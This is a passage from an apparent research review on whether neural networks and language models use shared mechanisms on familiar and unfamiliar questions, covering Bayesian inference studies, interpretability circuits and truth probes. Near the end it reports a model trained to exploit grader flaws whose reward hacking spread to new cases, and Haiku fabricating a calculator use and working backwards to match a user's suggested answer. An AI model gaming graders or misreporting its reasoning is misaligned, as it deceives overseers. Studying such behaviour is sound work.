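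The full network is the best evidence in this section that one learned procedure can work beyond its training. Swapping the labels of the hidden states made practically no difference to it either. But longer sequences are only mildly unfamiliar, since every step calls for the same update as before. Agarwal and colleagues also limit their claim to problems the network can solve by updating one step at a time.

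Reuter and colleagues came closer to the question about the seller by directly scoring answers about hidden variables. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), they trained transformers on several statistical models and compared the networks' posteriors for the hidden variables with those from MCMC. The posteriors were often close, even when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar result for a different estimation problem, in which a pretrained transformer was "remarkably close" to the exact Bayesian estimator. On data sets of a different length than those in training, the transformer behaved roughly like a tempered posterior.

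### Faithful to the wrong model

A network that calculates the posterior should also be wrong where the posterior is wrong. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) tested this with sequences of 64 symbols. Each symbol stands for a pair of values, like the row and column of a square on a chessboard, and in training the two values always change independently. Feder and Urbanke then shuffled the symbols so that the values no longer changed independently, and gave the network no indication of the change.

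An ideal Bayesian calculation that still assumes independence can't recover from this, however long the sequence is. After 1,024 symbols in the harder of two versions, its loss was 2.299 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor using the true probabilities, and the transformer's was 2.309 bits higher. The wrong assumption therefore accounted for about 2.3 bits of each gap, and the network's own shortcomings added about 0.01 to the transformer's. The agreement was less close early in the sequence. After 32 symbols, a two-layer network differed from the Bayesian calculation by 0.209 bits, and four-layer networks differed by 0.062 bits.

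This result supports the shared-mechanism argument as far as inference error is concerned, since inference error stayed small in conditions that training never included.

A network's size can affect which model it matches. In another of Feder and Urbanke's tasks, the network has to discover in each sequence which pair each of 16 symbols stands for. After 1,024 symbols, the ideal calculation was losing 0.038 bits per symbol, and a cruder one that ignored the pairs was losing 0.124. Two-layer networks were losing 0.134 and 0.143 bits, about as much as the cruder calculation. Eight-layer networks with more training were losing 0.040. The small networks may have learned something like the cruder calculation, although similar losses don't prove that they used the same method.

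### The right calculation in unfamiliar terms

A network's calculation may depend on what things are called, even though Bayes' rule doesn't. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), a hidden rule turns each number from 0 to 15 into another. Half the time the rule is a shift, which adds a fixed amount and goes back to 0 after 15, and half the time it pairs the numbers arbitrarily. Three examples that all fit the same shift raise the probability of a shift to 99.5%. A network with 25 million parameters learned the task with an average error of 0.008 bits.

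The researchers then replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols and began each sequence with a key giving their order. The same network's error rose to 1.42 bits, which isn't surprising because it had never had to use a key. But networks trained on sequences with keys also failed, with errors of 1.28 bits for 2.8 million parameters and 1.17 bits for 316 million. A network trained only to read the key was right every time, so reading it was not the difficulty. A network that had to read the key and then add was right only 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

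Arbitrary symbols caused no trouble under a different rule, in which A turns into B whenever B turns into A. A network can spot this pattern by matching symbols, without arithmetic, and the error was 0.009 bits. So a network may be excellent at one calculation and still not use it on a question that needs the same calculation in other terms. If questions about intentions use terms that a network cannot connect to what it does with parcels, its record on parcels is not evidence about its answers on intentions.

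Dalal and colleagues also tried this last task on five general-purpose language models, all since replaced by newer ones. GPT-4o's error was 0.60 bits. Its predictions were right 21.4% of the time when it answered immediately, but only 9% of the time when it was asked to reason step by step. The researchers used one prompt and few samples, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is an example of one model producing answers in two ways with different success rates.

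Other networks lose accuracy more gradually. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer that had to use data to decide which of two hypotheses was true. The best method is to compare how likely the data are under each hypothesis. When the researchers tripled the size of an irrelevant shift in the data, the network's accuracy fell from about 78% to 64%, and the correlation between its output and the result of the correct comparison fell from 0.86 to 0.57. They conclude that the network had learned a good local approximation of this comparison.

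### Procedures that trade places

A coin example shows how two different procedures can perform almost equally well in training. Suppose every coin in training comes up heads either 20% or 80% of the time. A network could memorise these two kinds of coin and work out which one produced the flips, or it could treat every bias from 0% to 100% as possible. If 20 of the first 100 flips are heads, the memorising procedure gives a 20% chance of heads on the next flip, and the general one gives 21%. If 40 are heads, which is typical of a coin that training never included, the general procedure gives 40%. The memorising procedure still gives 20%, because 40 heads in 100 flips favour the 20% coin over the 80% coin by about a trillion to one.

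Raventós and colleagues studied this choice in 2023 with networks that had to infer a hidden linear formula from examples. As *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) summarises the result, networks trained on few formulas behaved as if they had memorised them. With enough different formulas, they switched to the general procedure, even though memorising would still have given the best score in training. Park and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison for random sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before it. Wurgaft and colleagues extended it to further tasks, including drawing balls from urns, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025).

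The switch helps with unchecked queries, because here the network becomes more accurate on new formulas by departing from the posterior it was trained to match. But a network can also switch back. Carroll and colleagues found that with an intermediate number of formulas, networks first approach the general procedure and later move towards memorising. Aswadi and colleagues saw the same with 32 formulas, and in the urn and sequence tasks. Since memorising scores best in training, someone watching only the training score could see steady improvement while the answers on new formulas got worse.

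A network can also combine two procedures. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), a network first learned to solve a task from the examples in its input, then ended up combining those examples with what it had memorised. The paper warns against assuming that a network's strategy stays the same during training, even if it looks stable at some point. Evidence that a system answers two questions in the same way therefore applies only to the version tested.

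### Beliefs behind the predictions

Networks can also make the same predictions while having different beliefs about what is hidden. Suppose two boxes together weigh 1 kg. One person might think that each weighs about half a kilogram, while a second thinks that one box is empty and the other weighs 1 kg, without knowing which. For both people, the average estimate is half a kilogram for each box and zero for the difference between them. But the second person is sure that the weights differ by a full kilogram. Aswadi and colleagues give a mathematical version of this example to show why judging a network's beliefs by its average predictions is risky.

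Their alternative is to have the network generate many continuations of its input, then to calculate the hidden value each one implies. For a coin, that value is the share of heads in a long continuation, and the spread of those shares is the network's posterior for the coin's bias. After 5 heads in 32 flips, this posterior was close to the exact one.

On the formula task, the posterior recovered from a network trained on eight formulas matched the memorising procedure on familiar data but matched neither procedure on unfamiliar data. The researchers don't know whether the network was doing something else or their method had failed, because the method assumes regularities in the network's continuations that are hard to verify.

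The method also needs a hidden quantity that could be calculated from enough data, such as a coin's bias, which is the share of heads in an endless series of flips. A seller's intention isn't the long-run share of anything, so there is nothing to calculate from the imaginary sequences.

### A test that needs no answers

Bayesian inference has a property, called the martingale property, that can be tested without knowing the truth. A Bayesian's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they could hold after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who can predict that their probability will rise on average should have raised it already. In the small world model, 26% of sellers with late parcels go silent, which raises the probability of cheating to 31%, and 74% keep replying, which lowers it to 2.7%. The weighted average is 10%, the same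 as the prior.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested whether language models' predictions drift when no outside information comes in. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), the test has a model generate further data, adds them to its input, and checks for drift. The predictions shouldn't drift on average, but those of GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B all drifted consistently, especially on longer sequences.

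A later paper, *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), accepts that these violations rule out exact Bayesian prediction. For instance, the order of independent coin flips should make no difference to a prediction, but a transformer reads the flips in order and may respond to that order. The paper argues that the total loss in predictive accuracy may still be small, and that researchers should measure this loss instead of grading models pass or fail.

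*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) measures the drift directly in the models' probabilities and finds that it is greatest early in a sequence. Training for self-consistency reduced it on every data set and for every base model in the study. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same idea to a model's reasoning by checking whether the model's starting belief predicts the direction in which that belief will change. If models that start out fairly confident in a claim regularly end up more confident, they are probably reinforcing their starting belief instead of weighing evidence.

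These tests are useful because they work as well for questions about the seller's intentions as for questions about his parcel. A failure would show that the system's answers about intentions aren't Bayesian, however accurate it has been about deliveries. Passing is weaker evidence, because a system that always answers 10% never drifts and would pass too. For the same reason, training that removes the drift may leave the answers no closer to the posterior.

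### Good orbits and wrong forces

Planetary motion is a real example of a hidden quantity behind observable data. Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, and Newton later explained the orbits with a force that nobody can see. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that had learned the orbits had also learned the force.

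Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it a little further on some examples of the forces, had it predict the rest, and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all nonsensical, and three did not include the distance. When the predictions came instead from a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law all five times.

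A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier star, so orbits alone may not contain enough information. To allow for this, the researchers included two force measurements from each test system in the extra training, so that the network only had to work out how the force changed with distance. The results were also poor when they trained the network on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

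Vafa and colleagues studied networks that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. The networks almost always chose legal moves. When trained further to reconstruct the board, they often got pieces wrong, but the same moves were legal on the wrong board as on the right one. They seemed to keep only as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move. Similarly, a network can predict deliveries without distinguishing a cheat who gives in to complaints from a disorganised honest seller, if their parcels are equally likely to arrive.

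Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the original network received its data. It treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it first had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. The researchers gave their own networks coordinates as ordinary numbers. They varied how many past positions a network received, then measured how accurately a simple formula could calculate various quantities from the network's internal activity, with 1 as a perfect score.

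| Past positions available | Score for the force | Score for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When given two positions, the network seemed to calculate forces, as Newton did, and when given 100 it seemed to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. The ellipse-fitting network predicted orbits better, because using many positions makes it less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the better predictions would therefore have meant choosing the one with the worse representation of the force. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in new situations.

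Training favored representing forces only if that helped these networks predict positions. The Scientist AI proposal would try to change that by making hidden facts part of the explanation for each record. The orbit experiments are therefore most relevant to its fast route, where the network can go straight to a prediction. They also give a reason to check what the hidden facts in the slow route's explanations stand for.

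### When the simulator is wrong

Scientists who use amortized inference know that their simulators leave things out, and have looked for ways to detect when this matters. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt and colleagues, 2024) uses a network that compresses each data set into a few summary numbers. If the summaries of real data look different from those of simulated data, the simulator is probably wrong.

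The method's success depends on what information the summaries keep. In one experiment, the task was to estimate two averages from noisy data, so two summary numbers were enough. But a network with only two summary numbers couldn't detect that the noise differed from the simulator's, whereas a network with more than it needed could. A network that keeps only what its task requires can miss changes in anything else. This is a reason for a detector of strange questions about sellers to look at more than the features that matter for deliveries.

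A different approach trains the network on real data without knowing any of the hidden values. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) relies on a consequence of Bayes' rule. For any hypothesis,

P(data) = P(hypothesis) × P(data given hypothesis) / P(hypothesis given data)

The hypothesis doesn't appear on the left side, so the right side must have the same value whichever hypothesis we use. Suppose a network gives a silent seller a 45% chance of being a cheat. The probability of silence is then 0.08/0.45, or 18%, if the hypothesis is "cheat", and 0.18/0.55, or 33%, if it is "honest". These values differ, so we know the network has made a mistake without finding out whether any seller is a cheat. If the network had given a 31% chance instead, both values would be 26%.

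Training can reduce such disagreements on whatever messages real sellers send, including kinds that the simulator never produced. This is a direct way to reduce inference error on unchecked queries, which an ordinary record can't cover. It requires an explicit model of the prior and likelihood, and it pulls the network towards that model's posterior even if the model is wrong.

### Drifting towards the average

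Early theory gave mixed support for the idea that, without any such correction, a network would give wild and overconfident answers to strange inputs. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) argues that a simple type of network extrapolates poorly on most tasks where the true relationship isn't a straight line, but proves that it can continue a straight line if the training data are suitable.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more reassuring pattern in networks with complex inputs such as images. As the inputs became less like the training data, the answers often moved towards a constant, which was usually close to the best answer the network could have given without using the input. The pattern appeared on eight data sets, with different training objectives, and in both transformers and image-recognition networks.

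For a network trained on the small world model, the constant would be a 10% chance that a seller is a cheat, which is the overall share of cheats. Falling back on this figure is cautious when the alternative is a confident guess. But whether the average is a safe answer depends on the question. If only 1% of the actions in a guardrail's training data are harmful, a guardrail that answers with the average assigns a 1% risk to even the strangest action an agent can propose. With ρ at 0.1, that answer fails the test of epistemic caution whenever the posterior risk is above 10%.

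Kang and colleagues show that designers can make decisions safer by using a network's tendency to fall back on the best constant answer. For example, they could set up the training so that this answer is to block the action. But the fallback works only if the input registers as unusual in the network's internal activity. The vision model in Alcorn's experiment labelled a scooter a parachute with high confidence. Similarly, a question about a seller's motives, asked in ordinary words, may register as no more unusual than a question about his parcel.

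## What happens inside language models on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Researchers can look inside a network while it answers a question to find out whether it treats the question as unusual. They have done this with several language models trained on ordinary text. Nobody designed the procedures these models use, so researchers have to reconstruct them from the models' internal activity.

### How researchers trace an answer

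A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a series of layers. For each token, each layer produces thousands of numbers called activations. A single activation is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something people can name, such as Texas.

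A feature can be active while a model answers a question without contributing to the answer. To test whether it contributes, researchers turn the feature up or down, or replace one component's activations with those from a different question, and see whether the answer changes. The components that matter for a task make up its circuit.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps behind individual answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The method, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes, starts by training a replacement model to imitate part of the original. Haiku's replacement model had 30 million features. For each answer, the researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features influenced each other and the answer.

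In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected if Texas was a real intermediate step. But the graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model can reach a single answer by two routes at once.

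These graphs leave a lot out. The replacement model is an imperfect copy, so each graph contains error nodes that stand for whatever the copy fails to reproduce. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, describes two scores, replacement and completeness, that measure how much these errors leave unexplained. The method also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it can't show why the model drew on one part of the text rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the questions they tried. Even their successful cases, which make up most of the paper, capture a small fraction of what the model was doing.

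### Familiar and unfamiliar names

When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answers "Basketball". When asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it has no information about, it apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. The graphs suggest that refusing is the default. Features for "can't answer" are active whenever a user asks something. Features for Michael Jordan suppress them by activating "known answer" features, but nothing suppresses them for Michael Batkin. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

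The switch can also fail without any intervention. Haiku attributed a famous paper to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had not written it, but declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. In Karpathy's case, some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar. When the researchers turned these features down far enough, the model declined to answer.

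Unexpectedly, turning up the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues generally had to push features far beyond their natural strength to see an effect. They take these results as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

In earlier work with open models, *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They found features that were active almost only on names the model had facts about, and others that were active almost only on names it didn't. The same features worked for all four subjects. Turning up an "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse nearly every question, but the effect was weaker in the two larger models.

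The "unknown" feature also made later parts of the network attend less to the name. Those parts normally retrieve facts about it, such as a player's team. So for an unfamiliar name, the model partly switches off fact retrieval rather than just running its usual procedure on poorer information.

Later work suggests that errors also come in different kinds. *HalluSAE* (2026) links some features to errors in which a model gives a wrong number, and others to errors in which it replaces one name with another.

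### Real and pretended calculations

Haiku used two sets of features to add 36 and 59. One estimated that the sum was near 92, while the other calculated that it ended in 5, since the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. Asking the model therefore doesn't show people how it reached an answer.

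Readers can't rely on a model's written working either. Lindsey and colleagues compared problems that required either the square root of 0.64 or the cosine of 23,423. For the square root, the graph of the model's internal steps showed it working out that the square root of 64 is 8. For the cosine, which it can't calculate this way, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and gave a number. The graph showed no sign of a calculation.

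In another version of the cosine problem, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and reported a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reported cosine changed to match. On the square root problem, the model got 8 whatever the user suggested.

The same network produced both kinds of written steps, and they looked equally orderly. Checking many of the model's square roots would have given no reason to trust its cosines. But the researchers chose these problems with a clear idea of what they would find, and they can't rule out a calculation that the graph missed.

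### A bag of rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models have any general method for arithmetic. They tested two sizes of Llama 3 and two older models, Pythia and GPT-J, on problems such as 226 − 68. To find which components mattered in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they replaced components' activations with those from other problems. When they set everything outside the circuit formed by the important components to its average value, the model kept 96% of its score for the correct answer.

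Most of the important neurons in the circuit followed simple rules. For example, one neuron responded to subtraction problems with answers from 150 to 180 and supported the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even or fell within a certain range. Each neuron that responded to 226 − 68 added a little support for 158, and together they were enough to produce it.

The researchers needed only 200 neurons in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of the total, to reproduce most of the model's performance. They matched 91% of these neurons to rules on a list they had made. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

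Knowing how a pocket calculator works supports premise 3, but knowing how Llama subtracts has nearly the opposite effect. A thousand correct answers test only the rules Llama used to produce them, and the next problem may depend on different rules. However, the models in this study read numbers up to several hundred as single tokens, and Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

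Their results also illustrate the generality problem. They describe a single arithmetic circuit at the level of layers and attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. But about 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to that operation, so they treat the circuit as four separate circuits at the level of neurons. Whether the model adds and multiplies by the same mechanism therefore depends on which description we use. The neuron-level description seems more relevant to the shared-mechanism argument, because a fault in a neuron used only for multiplication would not affect the model's additions.

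### Recall and reasoning

A model's record on a thousand facts is weak evidence about the next one if the model stores each fact separately. The record is stronger evidence if the model uses a general method, because each correct answer tests the same method that the next one depends on. Two studies tried to distinguish these cases, one by removing parts of a model and the other by studying its training data.

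*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that some changes to a network's weights hurt its predictions much more than others. The curvature in a given direction measures how sharply the training loss rises when the weights move that way. Average curvature is fairly high in directions that many inputs use and low in directions that matter for only a few, though it may be high for those few inputs. Removing the low-curvature directions should therefore damage specialised mechanisms and spare general ones.

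The researchers did this in three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, keeping the directions that made up 60% of the total curvature. They then compared the edited model's performance with the original's.

| Type of task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
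| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

In one problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote out exactly the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On factual questions, accuracy fell most for rare facts. It fell by 78% relative to the original model on companies' chief executives but barely changed on countries' largest cities.

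The results show that recall and calculation depend on parts of the network that logical reasoning mostly doesn't need, but they don't show why. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that a low-curvature direction could be part of a precise and sophisticated method rather than a memorised answer. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so it did not affect memorised material alone.

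In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on 40 factual and 40 mathematical answers from two language models. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a given document had been given more weight in training. The models were two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

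The smaller model's 500 most influential documents for a question included one with the answer in 55% of factual cases but only 7.4% of mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The influential documents for mathematical questions often showed a method instead. For all 20 questions about the slope of a line, the larger model's top 100 included documents that explained how to calculate a slope, using code or equations.

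A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas the documents that helped with different factual questions were mostly unrelated. Similar wording doesn't seem to explain this, because the correlation mostly disappeared for control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. The documents' influence also didn't carry over much between different kinds of mathematics, so a good record on slope questions is better evidence that a model will answer the next slope question correctly than that it will solve an equation.

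The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the study may have missed the documents most important for reasoning. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained some of the answers to the mathematical questions, and these had little influence. They also left out the later training that taught the models to follow instructions, and treated attention as fixed.

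No training document records what the seller of a late parcel intended, so a model can't answer a question about his intentions by recalling the fact. It would have to work from his messages, which is more like answering from a supplied text. Abilities of that kind survived the edit to OLMo, which is mildly encouraging. But the model could also recall what people usually write about sellers who stop replying, and neither study shows which it would do.

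### Steps that different questions share

Other results support premise 1 more directly. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same features across the three languages to represent size and the idea of an opposite. Separate features represented the language. The researchers then replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English question. The model gave a synonym in all three languages, although the replacement features had to be up to six times as strong as in the original question.

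Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the graphs, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after the researchers removed the less important connections. The overlap in features may understate how much computation the answers share, because two different features can serve the same mechanism. Across a broader set of translated paragraphs, Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did.

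The features for sums were also active in text that wasn't written as arithmetic. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where it helped predict when an observation ended. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

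A medical example is closer to inferring a seller's intentions. The question described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, had become active although the question never mentioned it. When the researchers turned these features down, Haiku instead suggested loss of appetite, which would fit a bile duct problem.

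Here the model seems to infer a hidden cause and use it to choose an observable symptom, as the Scientist AI's slow route would. If it does this often, checking its predictions about symptoms also tests its diagnoses. But this was a textbook case, and in a similar question about a man with signs of heart failure, the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model was comparing possible diagnoses.

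A shared mechanism can also carry harmful behaviour over to unfamiliar cases. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in graders. Its training texts described many such flaws, including high scores for recipes with chocolate and for poems followed by an extra rhyme. The model had practised adding chocolate but not rhymes, yet it added rhymes too, partly because of features that represented the scoring flaws. Turning those features down cut the probability of an extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

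The same features also contributed to the chocolate, but less than features for ordinary cooking did. So practice had given the familiar case its own direct route, making it less dependent on the general mechanism than the unpractised case was. The general mechanism did extend to new cases, as we would expect from the shared-mechanism argument, but it was a tendency to please the grader.

### How far circuits carry over

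Most of these examples involve one or a few questions. A stricter test is to find a circuit on one set of inputs and see whether it works on another.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines how a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The researchers replaced the places and objects with new ones, such as a harbour and a coin. The most important attention head contributed about as much as before (1.07 compared with 1.02 on the study's scale), and the model's preference for the correct name fell only slightly, from 3.73 to 3.47. The effects of individual features varied more. The test involved only mild novelty, because words like "harbour" and "coin" are familiar to a language model even though they had not appeared in the earlier experiments.

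*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports less stable results from comparing 136 pairs of variants of the same task, across four tasks and three models. The variants differed in details such as how many people a sentence mentions. Circuits that the researchers found on one variant often failed on the other. For arithmetic, though, they found no pairs that pointed to different mechanisms, so changing the wording doesn't always change the mechanism.

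According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), few studies had examined whether a task's circuit changes as its inputs become rarer, though earlier work had shown that the circuit can vary with the method for finding it, the form of the question and the position of a word. Most of the studies also used small models. Others have since extended the methods, for instance to four sizes of Qwen-3 in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026). *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses publicly available software to draw attribution graphs, tracing back from at most the 7,500 most influential features.

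In both the Qwen-3 study and Nikankin's work on sums, the researchers looked for circuits only on questions the model had answered correctly. This makes it easier to see how the model succeeds. But somebody deciding whether to trust an unchecked answer also needs to know what happens when the model fails, including whether it uses the same circuits.

### Different routes and different accuracy

If "one procedure" means a shared computation, these studies make premise 1 hard to defend for language models in general. A model like Haiku contains many procedures and often uses several at once. But this doesn't show that its answers to unfamiliar questions are worse. A person may know by heart that 12 × 12 is 144 and need pencil and paper for 13 × 17, and both answers can be reliable.

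Knowing how a model produced an answer changes which of its past results best indicate whether that answer is right. Suppose that a model has answered 1,000 checked questions, 900 by recalling facts, with 95% accuracy, and 100 by guessing, with 40% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 89.5%. If tracing shows that it guessed the answer to a new question, 40% is a better estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. To use this kind of evidence, people need to know how accurate the model is when it recalls facts and when it guesses, and most of the studies did not measure that.

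Ruis and colleagues could not compare the accuracy of recall and reasoning because they fixed it in advance by choosing kinds of mathematics that the models got right at least 80% of the time and factual questions of which each model got half right. Merullo and colleagues measured how much accuracy each kind of task lost when they damaged the network. This shows how fragile an ability is, but a fragile ability can be very accurate in an undamaged network. Lindsey and colleagues mostly examined single answers.

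Ferrando and colleagues connected routes with accuracy, but partly by definition, because they counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Their more useful result is that when a conversational version of Gemma did answer a question, a feature active just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73. This is better than guessing, but the feature would still misjudge many answers.

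Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rules applied to the wrong ones, contrary to what the researchers expected, but in total those rules gave the correct answer slightly less support. The same set of rules thus produced both right and wrong answers, so nobody could tell whether an answer was right from the fact that Llama had used those rules.

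*At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers added typing errors to the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and measured how much the scores fell.

| Model | No typing errors | Errors in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
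| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

The typing errors also activated additional features in Llama, the only one of the three models whose internal activity the researchers could see. In a tiny model they had trained on children's stories without typing errors, misspelling every word activated nearly 30% more features. Strange inputs activated more features while accuracy fell, but this doesn't prove that the extra features caused the mistakes. Newer models may handle misspellings better.

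However, anyone can still check the answer to a misspelled question. Whether a question resembles the training data doesn't determine whether anyone can check the answer, so all four combinations are possible.

| | Checked | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Did Richard III have the princes in the Tower killed? |
| Unfamiliar | What is the cosine of 23,423? | Did this seller ever mean to send the parcel? |

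The studies compared familiar and unfamiliar questions whose answers people can check. None of them traced an answer about a real person's hidden intentions. Their results apply to the question about the seller's intentions only if that question is hard for a model because it is unfamiliar, rather than because nobody could ever correct the training data about hidden intentions.

The question about Richard III shows why that matters. The two princes disappeared in 1483, and historians have written about their fate at length without settling it. A model could answer by recalling the most common verdict. Tracing would then show the same mechanism the model uses to recall well-documented facts about other kings. That mechanism has been very accurate, but on questions where the books were right, and nobody knows whether they are right about the princes.

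## Whether language models carry one internal signal for truth

A model that recalls the usual verdict on the princes may also classify that verdict as true or false in its activations. If it did this the same way for every claim, people could learn to recognise the signal on claims they can check, then look for it on claims they can't, such as "The seller never meant to send the parcel". Since 2023, several groups have looked for such a signal and found one that carries over between many kinds of claim, but it fails on some that matter to the shared-mechanism argument.

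### A direction in the activations

Suppose a network has only two activations at the end of each statement. Over many statements about parcels, they average (1, 2) when the statement is false and (5, 2) when it is true. The vector from the false average to the true one is (4, 0), which is the network's truth direction for parcels. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies the activations by fixed weights, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Here it can use the first activation alone and classify a statement as true if that activation is above 3.

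Whether this probe also works on intentions depends on where those statements lie.

| False intentions | True intentions | Vector | Angle to parcel vector | Parcel probe on intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (5, 2) | (4, 0) | 0° | Works equally well |
| (2, 1) | (4, 3) | (2, 2) | 45° | Works, but with half the gap |
| (3, 0) | (3, 4) | (0, 4) | 90° | Can't tell true from false |
| (5, 2) | (1, 2) | (−4, 0) | 180° | Gets everything backwards |

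The cosine of the angle is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For the second row it is (4 × 2 + 0 × 2) / (4 × 2.83) = 0.71, which gives 45°. The probe can fail even when the angle is small. If the averages for intentions were (6, 2) and (10, 2), the angle would be 0°, but the probe would classify every statement as true.

The ordinary measure of the angle between two probes, their cosine, counts all combinations of activations equally, but in real networks many combinations hardly vary. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared probes for different kinds of claim. The ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in how well a probe for one kind worked on another, while a version that gives little weight to combinations that barely vary explained 98%.

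### Early hopes and doubts

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark reported truth directions that carried over between topics. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares some of their results with those of a simple baseline. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were 97% accurate on Spanish-English translations, in models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, while the baseline was 49% accurate. But probes trained only on "larger than" were 7% accurate on "smaller than" in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% accurate in the larger one. Because 7% is much worse than guessing, that probe had found something close to the last row of the table.

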